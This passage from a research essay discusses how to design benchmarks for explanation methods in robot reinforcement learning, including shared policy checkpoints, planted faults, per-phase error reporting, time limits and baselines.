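A benchmark can handle the variety of explanations in two ways. A *type-based* benchmark compares explanations of a single form, such as decision trees, on the same tasks using the same metrics. Some of the tasks should be simple enough for a tree to represent the best policy, as in CartPole, so that a poor result can be attributed to the method rather than to the limits of trees. An *objective-based* benchmark sets a purpose, such as helping people predict what the robot will do, and accepts any form of explanation that might serve it.

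XRL-Bench is type-based and EvalXRL is objective-based, although neither includes tests with people. The case for building both kinds is that they answer different questions. A type-based benchmark helps an engineer who has already chosen to use a decision tree find the program that makes the best one, while an objective-based benchmark helps an engineer whose robot stumbles decide whether to use a tree at all. Benchmarks have also helped other parts of machine learning by giving researchers a common problem and a reason to compete on it.

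The main argument against a benchmark is that researchers will improve the score instead of the explanations. If the score were closed-loop reward, for example, Acero and Li's boosted trees for walking would beat a perfect copy of the expert policy they were meant to explain, because they behaved differently and earned over 10% more reward. A repair score has a similar weakness. A tool that printed "set the discount factor to 0.99" would score very well on one of the faults used in EvalXRL without helping anyone understand the policy. Rachum and colleagues accept that a method could raise their score without improving understanding.

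Tests on people can mislead too. Xiong and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on human judgement can reward explanations for being persuasive, and they left such tests out of XRL-Bench.

These are good reasons not to rank every method by a single number, but much weaker reasons not to share tasks and policies. Sharing them would let researchers compare results even if they disagreed about scores. Rachum and colleagues expect different methods to help with different faults. If they are right, a table of results by fault would be more useful than an overall winner.

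### What a robot benchmark would need

A benchmark would start with a set of *checkpoints*, files that contain the exact weights of trained policies. Each should come with the simulator version, the control rate and any rescaling of the inputs. HalfCheetah and the A1 would make a good first pair because HalfCheetah uses torques and the A1 uses joint targets. Each robot should have several checkpoints, trained from different random seeds, so that a method can't succeed by suiting one unusual gait. Sharing the weights matters most for work on neurons and features, because their meanings can change whenever someone retrains the network.

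Some of the policies should contain planted faults, which would supply the missing right answers. An engineer could add 0.1 radians to one thigh sensor's readings, or reward a policy for using one leg less. To test rankings of inputs, the engineer could take two A1 inputs that usually agree, such as a joint's angle and its previous target, and disconnect the previous target by holding its input weights at zero throughout training. The network then cannot use that input directly, so any explanation that ranks it highly is wrong about the network, even if its surrogate has an R-squared of 0.98.

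Testing phase maps requires a different kind of known answer. Raffin and colleagues' wave controller could provide one because it has no learned phases, so a method that reports any must be wrong.

Because the actions are continuous, the benchmark should measure errors relative to each joint's normal variation and report them separately for landing, support and flight. Yasui and colleagues' models fitted worst when the cheetah's front leg landed. An average across phases would hide that weakness, even though a wrong torque is most likely to matter at landing.

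The benchmark would also need a time limit, or methods that take minutes would be compared with methods that could run on the robot. A separate limit for each use would be fairer than a single one: one control step for automatic monitors, a few seconds for answers to an operator, and no limit for debugging. All entries should run on the same computer.

At least one test should be closed-loop, so that the robot's later movements depend on how accurate the explanation is. Repairing a fault is one option. Saulières describes another, by Wäldchen and colleagues, in which an agent plays Connect Four but sees only the squares that an explanation method marks as important. The agent wins more often if the method picks useful squares. For HalfCheetah, researchers could train a new policy on only the six inputs that a method ranks highest and see how well it runs. This would show which inputs are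 useful for running, but not whether the original network used them, so researchers would also need to run the test with disconnected inputs.

Every score needs a baseline without the explanation. For rankings this is a random order, for people it is a video of the robot, and for a coding agent it is the same task without the method. Ahmed and colleagues included such a baseline in their work on failure detection. Their named features scored 0.991 on π0.5, while a monitor using all the raw activations scored 0.988. The score is the chance that a failed run looks more suspicious than a successful one. The names made the alarms easier to interpret but added little to detection by this measure.

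All of this could begin in simulation, where faults are easy to plant and falls don't damage hardware. In a later round, one laboratory with a physical robot could test the best few methods on the same checkpoints. Other groups would submit software, so they would not need to own the robot. The laboratory would first have to check that each planted fault still shows up on the real robot, because sensor noise and uneven ground could mask a small one.
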